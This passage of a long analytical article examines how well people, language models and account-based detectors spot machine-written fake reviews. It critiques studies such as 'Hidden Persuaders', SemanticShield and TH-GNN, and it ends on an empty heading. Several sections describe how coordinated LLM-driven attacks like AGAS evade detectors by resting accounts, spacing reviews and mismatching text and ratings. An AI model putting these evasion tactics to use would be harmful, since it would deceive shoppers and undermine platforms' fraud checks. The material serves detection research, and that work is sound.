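The human and machine-written reviews should cover the same products and have similar lengths and star ratings. Otherwise readers may succeed by noticing, say, that the fakes are longer, which might not be true on a real site. In a reader test run alongside their detector, Gambetti and Han paired each human restaurant review with a GPT-3 review that was at most 30 words longer or shorter, and asked 80 people to pick the machine-written one in 38 pairs. Participants could answer that they were unsure. They were right 57 per cent of the time. Accuracy was about 62 per cent when both reviews described the same restaurant and 53 per cent when they did not, so comparing two accounts of one place may help readers.

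Spotting a fake is easier when reviews come in pairs than on a review site, where readers don't know that exactly one of two reviews is fake. A more realistic test shows reviews one at a time or in a list. The tester then has to set and report the share of fakes, because accuracy depends on it. The table shows four imaginary readers.

| Reader | Real reviews recognised | Fakes recognised | Accuracy if half are fake | Accuracy if one in ten is fake |
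|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "real" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Answers "real" four times in five, at random | 80% | 20% | 50% | 74% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has some skill | 80% | 40% | 60% | 76% |

The first three readers learn nothing from the text, and each is 50 per cent accurate when half the reviews are fake. When one in ten is fake, the reader who flags no reviews is the most accurate of the four. Only the difference between the share of fakes a reader flags and the share of real reviews they flag shows skill. That difference is 20 percentage points for the last reader and zero for the others, so a test should report both shares.

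Readers should also state how confident they are in each answer. If confident answers are right more often, a platform can give more weight to reports from confident readers. A few questions with obvious answers will identify participants who click at random. Gambetti and Han discarded 10 of their 90 responses for inattention.

The test needs many different reviews as well as many readers, because having a thousand people judge the same ten fakes would show only how convincing those ten are. Even human-written reviews from before ChatGPT may include some fakes.

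### From hired writers to GPT-4

In the best-known early test, people wrote the fake reviews. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 people a dollar each to invent a glowing review of a Chicago hotel, as if they worked in its marketing department. They combined these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, chosen to have similar lengths. Three student volunteers judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake, and got 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 per cent right. Only the first student did significantly better than guessing.

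The second student called fewer than 12 per cent of the reviews fake, and so recognised 95 per cent of the real ones but only 19 per cent of the fakes. When Ott and colleagues counted a review as fake if any of the three students suspected it, the bias towards "real" disappeared, but accuracy was still only 60.6 per cent. Telling judges the share of fakes in advance also reduced the bias but did not improve their accuracy much.

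For *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, to write five-star restaurant reviews one character at a time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw 20 reviews of a restaurant, up to five of them from the network, and flagged any they thought were fake. At the network's most convincing setting, the workers caught 16.2 per cent of its reviews, and 40.6 per cent of their flags were correct.

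About one review in eight was fake, so these figures imply that the workers wrongly flagged only 3.4 per cent of the real reviews and were right about 87 per cent of the time. If they had never flagged anything, they would have been right slightly more often, 87.5 per cent of the time.

Salminen and colleagues (2022) tested whether readers could identify product reviews written by GPT-2. Cee (2023), in *Fake Reviews*, reports that the readers were right 55.4 per cent of the time, which *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes as not significantly better than guessing. A classifier trained for the task was about 96 per cent accurate.

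With GPT-4, people lost that small advantage. Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, took 100 Yelp reviews from 2019 and had GPT-4 write 100 more about the same restaurants in a similar style. The 151 participants were right about half the time. According to Yale's summary of the study, *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can* (AAU), only six of them earned the bonus for classifying at least 16 of 20 reviews correctly. If everyone had been guessing, about one person would have earned it, so a few people may have had some skill.

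In a second experiment, 150 people rated reviews on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They recognised about half of the human reviews. But they mistook 64 per cent of GPT-4's reviews for human ones (Tech Newsday, *Tests unable to distinguish AI from human reviews*, 2024), and they were more confident when they made this mistake.

### The "Hidden Persuaders" studies

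In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng and colleagues ran three studies on the same 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews. OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1 wrote the other half from product information, imitating features the team had measured in real reviews, such as casual tone and occasional misspellings.

The first study tested 288 adults, recruited to match the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity. They knew that some reviews were machine-written. Each person saw all 50 reviews in random order beside the product information, labelled each one real or fake, and gave a confidence rating. Their average accuracy was 50.8 per cent.

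The table compares this result with the earlier tests where results for real and fake reviews can be separated. The last column averages the other two, which gives the accuracy expected if half the reviews in a test were fake.

| Test | Writer of the fakes | Real reviews recognised | Fakes recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | Paid people | 84.2% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Yao and colleagues | Recurrent network | 96.6% | 16.2% | 56.4% |
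| Kovács, second experiment | GPT-4 | About 50% | About 36% | About 43% |
| "Hidden Persuaders" | ChatGPT-o1 | 65.8% | 35.8% | 50.8% |

Readers recognised fewer than half of the fakes in every test, including the one where people wrote them. The share of real reviews they believed changed more between tests and was much lower in the two recent ones. Chatbots may have made people more suspicious, but the recent participants also knew they were looking for machine-written text, which could explain the difference. Undecided answers on Kovács's scale may also have lowered both the share of fakes recognised and the share of real reviews believed.

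Reports from readers like these would do almost nothing to help a platform find fake reviews. The participants flagged 35.8 per cent of the fakes and 34.2 per cent of the real reviews. If 3 per cent of a site's reviews were fake, about 3.1 per cent of the reviews they flagged would be fake, hardly more than in a random sample.

People's confidence averaged 67 and had no significant correlation with their accuracy. Over the course of the test, they became slightly more accurate but less confident, and their accuracy levelled off at around 51.5 per cent after about 35 reviews. Younger people did slightly better, but age accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation. Familiarity with language models made no measurable difference.

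The result is precise for these particular reviews but less so for machine-written reviews in general, because all 25 fakes came from one model and one set of instructions. The fakes were also longer on average, at 66 words compared with 36 for the real reviews, apparently because a few fakes were very long. Meng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in length, but a test on 25 reviews of each kind can easily miss a real difference.

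#### Language models as judges

The second study gave the same reviews to seven language models, three times each. The last column is again the average of the other two.

| Model | Real reviews recognised | Fakes recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1.3% | 50.7% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% | 46.7% |
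| Gemma-3-27B | 80.0% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

Six of the seven models behaved much like the imaginary reader who always answers "real". ChatGPT-o1 recognised its own reviews once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1, the exception, was wrong about most reviews of both kinds. Reversing its answers would have given 65 per cent accuracy, but with only 50 reviews, that could be chance. All seven models reported high confidence, between 80 and 91 on average. They were all in the top ten of a public leaderboard in March 2025. Newer models might do better on these reviews, since *Frontier models need only one text* found that the best closed models now match trained detectors.

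#### What made a review hard to classify

The third study looked for features that went with right and wrong answers. For people, the star rating mattered most. They tended to call a review fake more often when its rating was higher. The rank correlation between a review's rating and the number of people who judged it correctly was therefore negative for real reviews (−0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and positive for fakes (0.75).

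Both results follow from readers' distrust of enthusiastic reviews. This distrust changed their answers without helping them tell real reviews from fakes, and it probably made them less accurate in this test, because the real reviews gave 4.4 stars on average and the fakes 3.9. In a promotion attack, every fake review of the target gives a top rating, so suspicious readers might catch more than the 35.8 per cent found here, but they would also disbelieve many satisfied customers.

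The language models relied more on length, and tended to judge long reviews as real. Their accuracy rose with word count for real reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and fell with it for fake ones (−0.47). This analysis excludes Grok-3 because it gave the same answer every time.

Readers may be especially poor at spotting negative fakes written by language models. *Genuine or Fake?* (Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow, 2025) collected 906 judgments from 151 consumers, who were right 53.2 per cent of the time and did worse on negative machine-written reviews. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports the opposite pattern for fakes written by people, with judges scoring 61 per cent on negative reviews and 57 per cent on positive ones in an extended version of Ott and colleagues' data. A restaurant may therefore be unable to rely on readers to spot false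 complaints that a rival generates with a language model.

### Newer tests, warnings and practice

No direct replication of "Hidden Persuaders" with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The closest work, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), surveys 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026. Two used restaurant reviews, and both found accuracy close to 50 per cent. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text of any kind, only two were clearly above chance.

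That count slightly understates how well people can tell. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of participants, even where each had judged many texts, so studies with few participants could hardly ever count as clearly above chance. In one such study, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy course identified machine-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. Experience with a particular kind of text might therefore help a moderator too, although surgeons judging research manuscripts and lecturers judging academic writing did little better than guessing.

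Ramos also describes a chat experiment in which participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who did not. The experiment involved only 21 people, and someone in a conversation can ask questions, which the reader of a review cannot. The participants in "Hidden Persuaders" had a similar warning and still did no better than chance, so telling readers that some reviews may be machine-written is unlikely to be enough for them to identify which ones are.

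There is less evidence on training. Gambetti and Han showed participants 15 practice pairs before the test but had no comparison group without practice, so it's unclear whether the examples contributed to the 57 per cent. What people learn from such examples might also go out of date as newer generators appear.

None of these tests let readers open a reviewer's profile and read the account's other reviews. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a moderator with that access would do, since the moderator might notice that many accounts praise the same product.

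### How much fluency matters

Clumsy writing does give a fake away, as the strings of odd characters did in the CORE experiment. Yao and colleagues could adjust how random their network's writing was. At low settings it repeated itself, writing twice in one short review that the food was always great. At high settings it made spelling and grammar mistakes. The workers noticed the repetition more than the mistakes.

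Readers have struggled to spot generated reviews since at least 2019. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), 80 participants rated GPT-2's reviews as fluent as human ones and identified the fakes at close to chance. Raters in the ARG study by Chiang and colleagues also saw no difference in fluency.

Once a fake review reads normally, further polish seems to make little difference to readers. *Authentic or Fabricated* (2025) randomly assigned 302 people to read human restaurant reviews, polished machine-written ones, or machine-written ones with human-like errors. The three groups did not differ significantly in how fake, trustworthy or informative they found the reviews. The errors might have been expected to make the machine-written reviews more convincing, since participants in Kovács's pilot study had often identified human reviews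 by their typos and capital letters. Kovács then had GPT-4 imitate these quirks, and they no longer helped readers tell human reviews from machine-written ones.

The star ratings in *Hidden Persuaders* suggest that too much praise can make readers suspicious. There is less evidence that too much detail does. Length had no significant effect on people's accuracy in that study, and raters seemed to find ARG's most detailed reviews more informative than genuine ones. *How fakes make it through*, an experiment with 3,224 judgments by more than 400 people, found that length and readability bias readers in combination with factors such as whether the review is positive and the reader's personality, so a simple rule such as "distrust long reviews" would probably fail.

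### Being fooled and being persuaded

A test of whether readers can spot fake reviews can't measure how much those reviews change what people buy. A reader can mistake a fake review for a real one and still not want the product. A shopper can also doubt each review but be swayed by how many there are.

*Authentic or Fabricated* also measured persuasion. Participants first saw a restaurant's picture and its four-star rating and said how likely they were to visit. After they read five-star reviews, their intention to visit rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between human-written and machine-written reviews. The experiment could have missed a small difference, and people don't always do what they say they will.

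Yao and colleagues had found something similar with their much cruder generator. Workers rated the usefulness of each review they hadn't flagged as fake, from 1 to 5. The network's reviews averaged 3.15 and the real ones 3.28. The 3.15 leaves out the fakes that workers flagged, so it doesn't describe the network's reviews as a whole.

General suspicion doesn't seem to stop people from using reviews. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 95 per cent of 166 online shoppers sometimes or often suspected that reviews were fake, yet 93 per cent frequently consulted reviews before buying.

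Knowing that a machine wrote a text has a clearer effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. But someone who posts fake reviews will not label them as machine-written. If a platform used a text detector to label reviews, readers would also trust honest customers less if they had used a writing tool.

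None of these experiments recorded a purchase. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Consumer Behavior*, registered a trial that measures both how well people identify machine-written reviews and how much they would pay for products. The trial could show whether the people who are worst at spotting fakes also change their spending the most.

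## Testing accounts, timing and links between reviews

A seller with 40 fake accounts can give each one its own writing style, but all 40 still have to rate the same product. The platform's records show which products each account reviewed, when it posted and which devices it used. A detector that uses these records doesn't need to determine whether a person or a language model wrote a review. Some of these detectors have caught nearly every fake account in laboratory tests, but the results depend heavily on how the experimenters built the fake accounts.

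### How behaviour becomes a score

The oldest scores compare an account's ratings with everyone else's. A typical one, rating deviation from mean agreement, averages over the *N*ᵤ items that user *u* has rated:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

Here the barred *r* is the item's average rating and *n* is its number of ratings. Dividing by *n* gives more weight to items with few ratings, which are the easiest to promote.

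Suppose Eve's book has ten genuine ratings that average 3 stars. One of her fake accounts gives it 5 stars and rates nine well-known books, each with 100 ratings, half a star away from their averages. The account scores 0.0245, about five times as much as a genuine customer who rates ten well-known books the same way. But if 40 fake accounts do the same before the platform computes the scores, Eve's book has 50 ratings with an average of 4.6, and each fake account scores only 0.0053, almost the same as the genuine customer's 0.005. The platform can prevent this by using the book's average from before the new ratings arrived.

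Overlap in the items reviewed is harder to disguise. For two accounts with item sets *I*ᵤ and *I*ᵥ, a common measure is

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|I_u \cap I_v|}{|I_u \cup I_v|}$$

If two accounts have each reviewed ten products and four are the same, they have reviewed 16 different products between them, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. An account's score can be its highest overlap with any other account. Honest customers also review the same best-sellers, so shared obscure products are better evidence of a link.

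Nguyen and colleagues built similar checks into their coordinated attack, AGAS, which scores its own accounts and rests the most conspicuous ones:

$$\phi = \min(1,\; 0.4e + 0.3h + 0.3o)$$

In this score, *e* is the share of the account's ratings near either end of the scale, *h* is 1 if the account has praised the target, and *o* is the share of its items that at least two other fake accounts have also rated. An account scores 0.62 if half its ratings are near the extremes, it has praised the target, and 40 per cent of its items count as shared. A platform doesn't know which product is the target or which other accounts are fake, but it can compute a similar score for any product that has risen suddenly.

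Some detectors measure the network around an account. In *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give each account a single score based on how varied its neighbours are and how repetitive its pattern of connections is. Low variety and high repetition suggest a group working through a list of products. Their full detector classified up to 89.8 per cent of cases correctly on Amazon data and 88.3 per cent on data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. They note that new products are difficult for such methods because a few reviewers connected only to one product form almost no network.

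A platform can use timing to score an account by the gaps between its reviews, and a product by comparing the number of reviews in a day with the usual number. If a product normally gets two reviews a day and they arrive independently, the chance of 12 or more in one day is about one in 730,000. The platform can then calculate what share of an account's reviews fell on such days. However, a sale or a television mention also produces bursts of honest reviews. Lerman and colleagues consider more than 20 unverified reviews of one company in a day mostly unlikely under normal conditions, but the right threshold would be much higher for a large retailer than for a small restaurant.

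Finally, the platform can check whether an account's ratings match the text of its reviews. A program predicts the number of stars from each review's text, and the account's score is the average difference between the predicted and actual stars. Zhang and colleagues report that organised groups sometimes pair negative text with a high rating to avoid detectors that look only at content. This score would flag those groups, but it would also flag a customer who praises a kettle and gives it one star because the courier was late. It is unlikely to flag Gu and colleagues' simulated customers, because a language model writes their reviews to suit the rating. The platform can also compare a new review with the account's history, where a sudden change of subject or voice may mean that someone has taken over or bought the account.

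Each signal can have an innocent explanation, so detectors usually combine them. *Evi-VN* (2026) instructs a language-model auditor of Yelp reviews to give a high-risk verdict only on combined evidence, such as coordination or duplicated text, and tells it that "single weak cues are insufficient".

### SemanticShield: screening accounts, then auditing their histories

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics that take little compute to select suspicious accounts, then a language model to judge them. It flags an account if its ratings, compressed to a few numbers by principal component analysis, are too similar to those of any other account, or if too many of its items come from the least popular part of the catalogue. All other accounts pass as genuine without being checked by the language model.

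The language model then receives the titles and descriptions of every item the flagged account has rated and judges whether a real person would plausibly have chosen those items. It doesn't read the account's reviews. In one version, Llama-3-70B rates the account from 1 to 5, and accounts that score below 3 count as fake. Another version, SemanticShield, uses a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Li and colleagues trained on labelled accounts, penalising missed fakes more than false alarms.

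They tested both versions on film ratings from MovieLens, news reading from the MIND data set, and Amazon clothing ratings. The six attacks were the random and bandwagon attacks and four that use machine learning. The attack size was 1 per cent, and each fake profile had as many items as the average genuine one. The last column gives the calculated share of SemanticShield's flags that would be correct at that attack size.

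| Data | SemanticShield: fakes caught | SemanticShield: false alarms | Llama: fakes caught | Llama: false alarms | SemanticShield's flags that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 100% | 0.07% | 92.7% | 0.72% | 93% |
| News | 99.4% | 0.24% | 86.1% | 0.97% | 81% |
| Clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% | 91.6% | 2.29% | 66% |

CBS, an older detector that spreads suspicion from known fakes, caught 77 to 95 per cent of fakes, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. SemanticShield also caught at least 96.7 per cent of the fakes from two attacks that were not in its training data. All of SemanticShield's detection rates are consistent with tests on only 60 fake accounts, in which case each missed account would lower the rate by 1.7 percentage points.

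Even these very low false-alarm rates can make most flags wrong when an attack is small. If one clothing account in 1,000 were fake instead of one in 100, only about 16 per cent of the flagged accounts would be fake.

The attacks also suited the method, because none of them used products chosen to fit an invented person's tastes. The fake accounts' histories therefore probably looked incoherent to a model that reads product descriptions. AgentSA's simulated customers probably rate mostly popular items that suit their personas, so they might pass the screening and never reach the language model. Li and colleagues did not test this. They report the quality of other recommendations, which the attacks had hardly changed, but not how often genuine users still saw the promoted items after the clean-up. For clothing, the share of users whose top 50 recommendations contained an item they chose was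 2.57 per cent before the attack, 2.47 per cent after it and 2.55 per cent once SemanticShield removed the accounts it flagged.

### TH-GNN: combining links, text and time

TH-GNN, by Swarup and colleagues, combines most of these signals and is the only one of these detectors with published results against AgentSA, which was originally called Agent4SR. It represents the platform as a graph whose nodes are users, reviews and items. Each user is linked to the reviews they wrote and the items they rated, and each review is linked to the item it describes. Every link includes the time of the review. Each user node starts with five numbers: how many reviews the person wrote, the average and spread of their ratings, how many days they were active, and the average gap between their reviews.

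A graph neural network updates each node twice using information from its neighbours. It learns how much attention node *d* should pay to neighbour *s*, with separate weights for each kind of link, and adds a term for the elapsed time Δ*t* in seconds:

$$\varphi(\Delta t) = w \cdot \left[\sin\left(\omega \tfrac{\Delta t}{86400} + \psi\right),\; \cos\left(\omega \tfrac{\Delta t}{86400} + \psi\right)\right]$$

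Dividing by 86,400 converts seconds to days. The model learns *w*, ω and ψ, so it can give more attention to events that are minutes apart, or a week apart, if that helps identify fakes. The formula defines Δ*t* as the difference between the times of two nodes, but a user or item has no single time, and the paper doesn't explain which time it uses.

RoBERTa turns the text of each review and item description into a list of numbers. TH-GNN averages these lists for each user and combines the result with the output of the graph. A small recurrent network processes the logarithms of the time gaps between the user's reviews. A one-minute gap becomes 4.1 and a 30-day gap becomes 14.8, so rapid posting stands out and the longest gaps don't dominate. The final layers combine these outputs into a probability that the account is fake.

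Swarup and colleagues tested five attacks on MovieLens, Amazon books, Amazon clothing and Yelp, with attack sizes of 0.5, 1 and 5 per cent. The table gives the results for Agent4SR, averaged over the data sets and attack sizes.

| Detector | F1 | Fakes caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH-GNN | 0.825 | 83% | 4.4% |
| "SemanticShield" baseline | 0.716 | 75% | 9.6% |
| "Anti-FakeU" baseline | 0.705 | 75% | 11.0% |
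| Rating statistics | 0.675 | 73% | 12.5% |

The lead over SemanticShield means little, because the baseline isn't the method Li and colleagues published. The baseline, as Swarup and colleagues describe it, averages a user's review texts and flags users far from the average of genuine users. The published method doesn't use review text and audits the products instead. The Anti-FakeU baseline also differs from the published method. It calculates statistics on a graph of users and items, whereas *Anti-FakeU* (2023) builds a graph between users and trains a neural network to find the fakes.

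The text-based baseline gives odd results even for the detector that Swarup and colleagues describe. MovieLens has no reviews, so every user's text is represented by the same list of zeros, and the paper notes that the method should do no better than chance there. Yet its F1 was 0.71 to 0.80, about the same as on the three data sets with text.

The attack may not match the published one either. The reference for Agent4SR differs from the paper by Gu and colleagues in its authors and title, and gives an earlier year. The introduction describes profiles of 10 to 20 reviews, but the experimental settings give every fake account 10 per cent of the catalogue. For books, that would be 15,200 reviews per account, while the average genuine user wrote nine. A detector could find such accounts just by counting reviews, yet the rating-statistics baseline, which included profile length as a feature,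 missed more than a quarter of the fakes. Either the stated settings are wrong or the results come from something else.

### Where the fake reviews got their times

Swarup and colleagues don't report how they assigned times to the fake reviews, which is the most important missing detail. They must have added the times themselves, because Agent4SR produces ratings and text but no timestamps, and the other four attacks were also designed to produce ratings. If they gave all the fakes from one campaign nearby dates, TH-GNN could learn to recognise those dates, and its score would show only that it found a burst they had created.

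Their ablation test, which removes one part of the detector at a time, suggests that this matters. The results below are for an attack size of 1 per cent, averaged over the data sets and attacks. The last column gives the F1 implied by the two rates beside it at that attack size.

| Version | Fakes caught | False-alarm rate | Reported F1 | F1 implied by the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TH-GNN | 89.6% | 4.1% | 0.872 | 0.30 |
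| Without text | 86.1% | 5.7% | 0.839 | 0.23 |
| Simpler graph network | 85.2% | 6.1% | 0.830 | 0.21 |
| Without time | 84.3% | 6.5% | 0.821 | 0.20 |

Removing time caused the largest loss, and Swarup and colleagues conclude that time is the most informative signal. They say that even the classic attacks have a distinctive "flat injection timeline", but the experimenters set that timeline. The test therefore can't show how useful timing would be against an attacker who chose their own dates.

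For *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues had three language models write five positive reviews for each of 500 poorly performing Amazon products. They added these to the data under existing customers' accounts, as if someone had hijacked the accounts, at random times within five days of the product's first genuine review. Their detector, FraudSquad, combines the text with a graph that links reviews of the same product if they have the same star rating or date from the same month. The five fakes for a product always share a rating and nearly always a month, so the graph usually links them all.

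FraudSquad flagged the most suspicious 3 per cent of reviews, and 89 to 92 per cent of its flags were correct. The highest possible figure was about 93 per cent, since only 2.8 per cent of the reviews were fake. On a small set of real Yelp hotel reviews, labelled by Yelp's own filter, only 34 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. The gap between the two results could come from the timing, the machine-written text or Yelp's imperfect labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

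A fair test would keep the fake accounts and reviews the same and change only their dates. The tester could try three schedules: all the fakes on one day, the fakes spread over a year, and the fakes given the dates of randomly chosen genuine reviews. If a detector does much worse on the last two schedules, it has mainly learned to spot reviews posted on the same day.

### TH-GNN's false alarms

The reported F1 and false-alarm rate cannot both hold at the attack sizes in the paper. At an attack size of 0.5 per cent, there are five fakes for every 1,000 genuine users. With a false-alarm rate of 4.4 per cent, the detector flags 44 of those genuine users, so even if it catches all five fakes, only 10 per cent of its flags are correct and F1 is at most 0.19. Swarup and colleagues report an F1 of 0.806 for Agent4SR on MovieLens at this attack size, which would require fewer than three false alarms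 per 1,000 genuine users.

The paper gives the 4.4 per cent only as an average over three attack sizes, so the rate could have been lower for the smallest one. Averaging can't explain the ablation results, because they all use an attack size of 1 per cent, or ten fakes per 1,000 genuine users. At that size, a catch rate of 89.6 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.1 per cent give an F1 of 0.30, not the reported 0.872. The figures would agree if there were about 26 fakes for every 100 genuine users. The detectors may have been scored on a sample with extra fakes, but the paper doesn't mention one.

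The main results are also strangely regular. Each detector's false-alarm rate for a given attack is identical to three decimal places on all four data sets, although the data sets range from 6,040 to 294,000 users. From the easiest attack to the hardest, TH-GNN's rate rises in equal steps: 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4 per cent. The three baselines' rates also rise in equal steps. Separate training runs on different data would almost never produce such regular results. Until someone reproduces them, they are not good evidence that TH-GNN detects simulated customers or that it does so better than older methods.

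Nguyen and colleagues' tests suggest the opposite. Their five detectors used no review text, yet their F1 scores on AgentSA ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, as good as or better than TH-GNN's 0.825. But those tests also seem to have contained far more fakes than a real platform would.

### What an attacker loses by spreading out

According to Zhang and colleagues, organised groups already review the same products at different times so that their reviews don't look like a burst. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, by Feng, Yang and colleagues, describes newer attacks that also evade detection by limiting their cost and imitating ordinary users. These precautions should slow or weaken an attack, but the published experiments hardly measure by how much.

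AGAS, which can rest accounts between rounds, is the closest test. The five detectors scored an F1 of about 0.3 against it, yet it promoted items better than AgentSA with the same budget. This suggests that coordination need not weaken the attack. However, AGAS also chose its items differently and received feedback between rounds, so the gain may not come from pacing. Its rounds had no dates, and the implied false-alarm rates in that test were implausibly high.

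A seller who adds 43 fake reviews at one a week needs about ten months, and on average only 22 of the reviews are in place during that period. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of reviews, the seller would get about half the promotion that posting all 43 at once would have given over the same ten months. Genuine reviews would also keep arriving and dilute the fakes, and every account would have to survive for longer. Spreading out the reviews would not hide that the same accounts rated the same products.

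Reviews posted slowly can still be linked by shared devices and internet addresses. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that starts from one suspicious review, finds the 25 most similar recent ones, and then adds other reviews from the same users, devices and internet addresses. A language model examines these connections and explains its verdict. In a test on 300,000 reviews, 98.8 per cent of the reviews the system flagged were deceptive, and it found 90.1 per cent of the deceptive ones. Removing the users, devices and other shared records from the evidence reduced performance more than removing the related reviews. On the same data, FraudSquad reached an F1 of 0.641, below the 0.809 of an older method based on the network of products and reviewers. Public data sets don't include devices or internet addresses, so most academic detectors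 cannot use some of the best evidence a platform has.

### What to do with a suspicious account

The right response depends on how many honest customers the detector flags. The table shows a hypothetical platform with 100,000 genuine accounts and 500 fakes. It uses SemanticShield's rates for clothing and TH-GNN's rates for Agent4SR. These rates come from different attacks, so they don't show which detector is better. The last row is based on five minutes of an employee's time per account.

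| | SemanticShield's rates | TH-GNN's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts flagged | 499 | 417 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 510 | 4,400 |
| Share of flags that are fake | 49% | 9% |
| Hours to check every flag | 84 | 401 |

The platform could discount the flagged accounts by giving their ratings less weight when it trains the recommender. With TH-GNN's rates and a weight of one-fifth, the 500 fakes would have as much influence as 166 unflagged ones. The 4,400 flagged honest customers would lose most of their influence, but genuine users as a whole would lose only about 3.5 per cent of theirs. The loss would matter more for a product with five reviews, and for people with unusual tastes, whose ratings many detectors classify as abnormal. Discounting also doesn't change what shoppers see, unless the platform moves the flagged reviews down the page or leaves their ratings out of the displayed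 average.

Delaying new reviews gives the platform time to see whether others like them arrive. It also slows an attacker who needs feedback. If feedback for AGAS came a week after each round, its 18 rounds would take more than four months. If the platform delays an honest review by mistake, the customer only has to wait, but a delay also holds back urgent warnings, such as a report that a charger overheats. Delays would affect new products most because they have few older reviews.

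Checking by hand is the best way to correct a detector's mistakes if staff can see the account's history and connections. Readers who see only the text do little better than guessing. At JD.com, JARVIS's explanations cut the average checking time by 75 per cent, which would reduce the 401 hours in the example to about 100. The system acts automatically on high-risk cases and sends medium-risk ones to staff. Errors mainly waste time, but an overloaded team may also start approving the detector's results without really checking them.

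Removal does the most damage when it is wrong. At TH-GNN's rates, automatic removal would delete more than ten honest accounts for every fake one. Removal is easier to justify when several independent signals agree, for instance if 30 accounts share a device, reviewed the same obscure products and have no purchases. The platform should keep the deleted data so that it can restore accounts after an appeal. It should also retrain the recommender if it was trained on the fakes. It should be careful about also penalizing the product, because a rival could then get the product demoted by posting obviously fake praise for it.

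## Comparing test results with what happens on live platforms

Bought reviews raise sales on a live platform. The best evidence comes from Amazon in 2019 and 2020, when people still wrote the reviews. Researchers have since tried to measure how many reviews come from language models, but no published study seems to have measured how those reviews changed the output of a live recommender.

### Estimates of how many reviews are machine-written

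In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) ran the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products. In July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the detector flagged about 1.5 per cent of the Yelp reviews and 3 per cent of the Amazon reviews. A year later, it flagged about 2.3 per cent on Yelp and 6 per cent on Amazon.

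The flags from 2022 were probably almost all false alarms, and they give a baseline that most studies of this kind lack. If *s* is the flagged share, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of machine-written reviews that the detector catches, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{s - f}{r - f}$$

If ZeroGPT caught 90 per cent of machine-written reviews, about 3.4 per cent of the Amazon reviews and 0.9 per cent of the Yelp reviews were machine-written in mid-2023. If it caught 50 per cent, the shares were about 6.4 and 1.6 per cent. These estimates assume that the false-alarm rate stayed the same. They also leave out nearly a quarter of the Yelp reviews, which were too short for ZeroGPT to score.

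A more recent figure comes from Pangram, which sells a detector. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports that the detector flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products. Amazon chooses which reviews appear on a product's front page, so the 3 per cent may not hold for the rest of the site. Sellers of best-selling products also have less need for fake reviews than sellers of new products do.

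The two studies differ on whether machine-written reviews are unusually positive. Spero found that 74 per cent of the flagged reviews gave five stars, compared with 59 per cent of the others. Knight and colleagues found similar spreads of star ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews on both sites, as one would expect if ordinary customers were using ChatGPT to write up their own opinions.

None of these shares measures fraud. Foley, who leads Tripadvisor's work against fake reviews, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews on the site are not fake but come from travellers who want to polish their writing. Tripadvisor has an interest in saying so, but it can see account records that outsiders can't. The shares also exclude fakes written by people and machine-written reviews that the platform had already removed.

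Readers seem to value the flagged reviews less. Knight and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, these reviews received fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. In their experiments, people rated a review lower when they were told that ChatGPT had written it, whether or not that was true, but this effect largely disappeared when the review was labelled as coming from a verified experience. A site that sorts reviews by votes may therefore rank some machine-written ones lower, though a "verified" badge could prevent this.

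### Ratings after new model releases

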